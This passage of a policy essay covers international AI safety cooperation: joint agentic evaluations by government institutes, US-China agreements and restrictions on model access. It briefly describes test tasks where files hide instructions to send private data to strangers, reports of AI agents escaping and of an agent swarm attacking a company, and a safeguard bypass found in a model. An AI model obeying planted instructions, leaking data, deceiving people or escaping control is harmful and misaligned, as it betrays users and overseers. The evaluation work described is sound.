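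*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise in full. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. For the tests Singapore led, the institutes assembled 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, mostly from public collections, and translated them from English into eight languages.

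In some tasks, a user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passes by refusing. In others, the request is harmless, but a file the agent opens contains a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The agent fails if it obeys the instruction or refuses the harmless request. A third kind of task involves no attacker. For example, an agent that has to post tweets from a file should notice that one contains a password.

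Two models acted as agents and two others graded them, while people fluent in each language made their own assessments. The institutes were more interested in improving their methods than in rating the models, which Seah and colleagues do not name.

The observation that agents could have trouble handling sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them led the Singaporean and Korean institutes to study the problem together in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They used 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee, and pooled their scenarios, simulated tools and scoring criteria. The governments shared methods, much as Hinton proposed, but these methods detect faults and do not correct them. The faults are also fairly ordinary, and tests for fraud and careless handling of passwords reveal little about whether an agent would resist being switched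 off.

In 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose tests, how to get the best performance from a model and what records to keep so that others can compare results. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises the guidance.

According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members had earlier agreed that evaluations should be repeatable, but not on what evaluators should keep confidential. Canada's institute has since proposed that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold test material on hacking and on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, as well as details of how to bypass safeguards. That would protect most of the sensitive information that worried Bucknall and colleagues.

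The members do not contribute on equal terms. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined all three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, went from labelling results to writing ten fraud tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. Hinton's plan requires countries to test safety methods on their own frontier models, which most members could not do because they depend on American companies for access to such models.

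### What scientists and companies have signed

Individual researchers in the United States and China have cooperated more easily than their governments have. In April 2025, more than 100 people from universities, companies and institutes, including American and Chinese ones, met in Singapore to agree on what safety researchers should study. Their Singapore Consensus divides the subject into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. This list can help countries avoid duplicating work, but it contains no new methods.

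Three months later the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, came to Shanghai. The meeting ended the day before Hinton's speech, and he signed its statement. *Special Edition* (2025), by the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that the signatories warned of future systems that might deceive people and escape their control. They asked developers for assurances of safety, and called for investment in AI that is safe by design and for worldwide limits on AI behaviour that outsiders could verify. The signatories included the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, but the statement did not commit any government.

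Hinton also made his case to Chinese officials that week. He met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the 24 members of the Politburo, and told a vice minister of science and technology that AI safety was a promising area for global cooperation. Concordia AI notes that the official summaries omit which risks they discussed.

China's counterpart to the institutes in the network is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of leading Chinese institutions that introduced itself in Paris in February 2025. At the Shanghai conference, a government official publicly confirmed for the first time that the state had supported its creation. The association also presented updated voluntary commitments there, signed by 22 companies, to test their models and exchange experience with other countries. A website lists 43 ways in which companies carry out the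 commitments, but Concordia AI found the descriptions too general to reveal much about any company's practice, so a foreign developer could learn little from them.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 assesses research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how developers can reduce them. More than 100 experts worked on it, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. China was among the countries that backed it. The United States, which had backed the first edition, did not, although American experts contributed. Governments can use the report to see which safety methods have evidence behind them, but it draws on published research, so no state had to reveal secrets to produce it.

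On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and promised outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed.

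### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The table separates what official texts have recorded since then from what American leaders have announced in interviews and remarks.

| Meeting | In an official text | In remarks by American leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing further |
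| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI | A protocol to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents, and talks on AI in November | Xi likes the term "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI should remain under human control | People take part in military decisions, and there will be "joint guardrails" |

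Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, must make decisions on nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the understanding was the first of its kind between the two countries and that the official Chinese summary echoed the White House statement. It required little of either side, because neither had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector.

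Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 led to the agreement on a dialogue, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirms from the Chinese side. During the visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also announced the protocol on powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent thought China was willing to discuss such rules because the United States was ahead. An official who believes this will expect the United States to lose bargaining power as its lead shrinks, and may be reluctant to share anything that could help China catch up.

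The most concrete result so far is a channel for handling AI incidents, which the US and China agreed on during Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said both sides would also call AI "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, so American accounts of what Xi has accepted warrant some caution.

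If a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face in July broke into Chinese computers, Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a quick warning through an incident channel could correct that dangerous mistake. But neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. Whether the channel also helps make AI benign depends on what the alerts contain. A developer can learn from a report of how another company's agents escaped and how that company noticed, but would learn little from a message that an incident has occurred.

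Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be closer to Hinton's plan than anything else they have discussed. Bessent also said nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

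Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account mentions keeping AI under human control but names no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is therefore unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only a whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

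Trump announced the "joint guardrails" in Washington on 20 November. He gave no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) concludes that the trip mostly produced agreements to keep talking. Still, the announcement was a change for Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, their next chance to put something in writing.

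These events only partly fit Hinton's forecasts. Singapore, South Korea and European countries are doing much of the network's joint testing without the United States, as he expected. But he ruled out cooperation on autonomous weapons, and human control of weapons is the subject on which American and Chinese leaders have said the most. A possible reason is that each government already wants to keep its own weapons under control and can promise the other to do so without exchanging research.

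### Why governments withhold

American officials are increasingly guarded about access to frontier models. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Beijing had called such accusations groundless in July. The dispute makes joint safety work harder because testers and distillers both have to put many questions to a model and keep the answers. A Chinese institute that asked to test an American model would now meet suspicion even if it only wanted to study safety.

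Published methods avoid this problem, since a foreign institute can try them on its own model. But the American government has also restricted access to models in ways that affect safety researchers in friendly countries. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably separate foreigners from other users, so it switched the models off for everyone.

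The US imposed the controls because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, as Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* explains. Anthropic added a new safeguard, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June while reserving the right to impose them again. News of a weakness had led a government to cut off access for its own allies. Developers that expect the same response may hesitate to tell foreign institutes about weaknesses they find.

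In September, Britain's AISI did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1, although it had tested Anthropic's earlier models before their release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that a US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

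The White House restored AISI's access in October after lobbying by a British minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reporting from The Telegraph). Britain is one of America's closest allies and has perhaps the most experienced institute in the network. If even Britain's access depends on a decision in Washington, a Chinese institute cannot expect access. Hinton's plan avoids this problem only for countries with their own frontier models, chiefly the United States and China.

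Secrecy may also protect less than officials hope. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not prevent an adversarial country from stealing their models. If a rival may one day run a stolen American model, the United States has reason to want that rival to know how to keep it safe.

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Taken literally, this is not an objection to premise 6, because exchanging research does not regulate anyone. In practice, however, research exchange and regulation are hard to separate. Institutes that agree on how to test a model have taken a first step towards agreeing on which models should fail. An administration that wants to avoid agreeing on which models should fail may therefore be wary of agreeing on tests.

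China's complaint is almost the opposite. Xi opened the Shanghai conference in July 2026 and criticised the "overstretching" of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, connect this with the American restrictions that keep advanced technology from China. Xi offered 30 countries a Chinese AI tool for weather warnings and promised developing countries 5,000 training opportunities. Shortly before the conference, 29 countries, including Russia and Pakistan, signed an agreement with China to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang proposed in 2025.

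Xi mainly wants countries to share AI technology itself. To Beijing, a plan to share only safety methods can look like a way to preserve the American lead. China might accept it anyway, since safety methods are useful to a country that is behind. But Chinese negotiators may ask for chips or other technology in return, and the United States would probably refuse.

The analysts who spoke to ABC News after the Washington summit thought substantial cooperation between the United States and China was unlikely anytime soon. The political scientist Sarah Kreps says in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition.

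### How much effort goes into sharing

Malay Mail reported in April 2026 that Hinton guessed "maybe one percent" of AI work goes into safety. The guess is hard to check because nobody agrees on what counts. Scher and colleagues estimated that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. One percent of that would be 50 people, and these companies almost certainly have more than that working on safety, so the guess is probably too low for them. It may be closer for the industry as a whole. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counted research articles instead and classed about 2 percent of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 as safety research. That figure is better founded, but it is old and excludes everything companies do not publish.

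The part that governments share is much smaller. The report on the third joint exercise lists 70 contributors. If all of them had worked on nothing else for three months, which is surely an overestimate, the exercise would have taken about 18 person-years, or about 0.35 percent of the 5,000 person-years that the leading companies' technical staff work each year. The exercise was about testing, and the network's published work includes no comparable project on training AI to have acceptable aims.

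Most methods for making AI benign cross borders when companies and laboratories publish them, so Chinese and American researchers can read each other's work without waiting for their governments to meet. Anthropic, for example, published its recipe for training on ethical advice. The Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a set of safety projects in July 2025, including a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason about safety, and published a framework that any developer can use to manage severe risks.

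Publication only partly substitutes for Hinton's plan. Companies choose what to release, and they have little reason to publish methods that failed or that would reveal weaknesses in their products. Outsiders also cannot repeat an experiment on the model that matters most without access to it. Institutes in each country could fill both gaps if their governments let them publish their findings.
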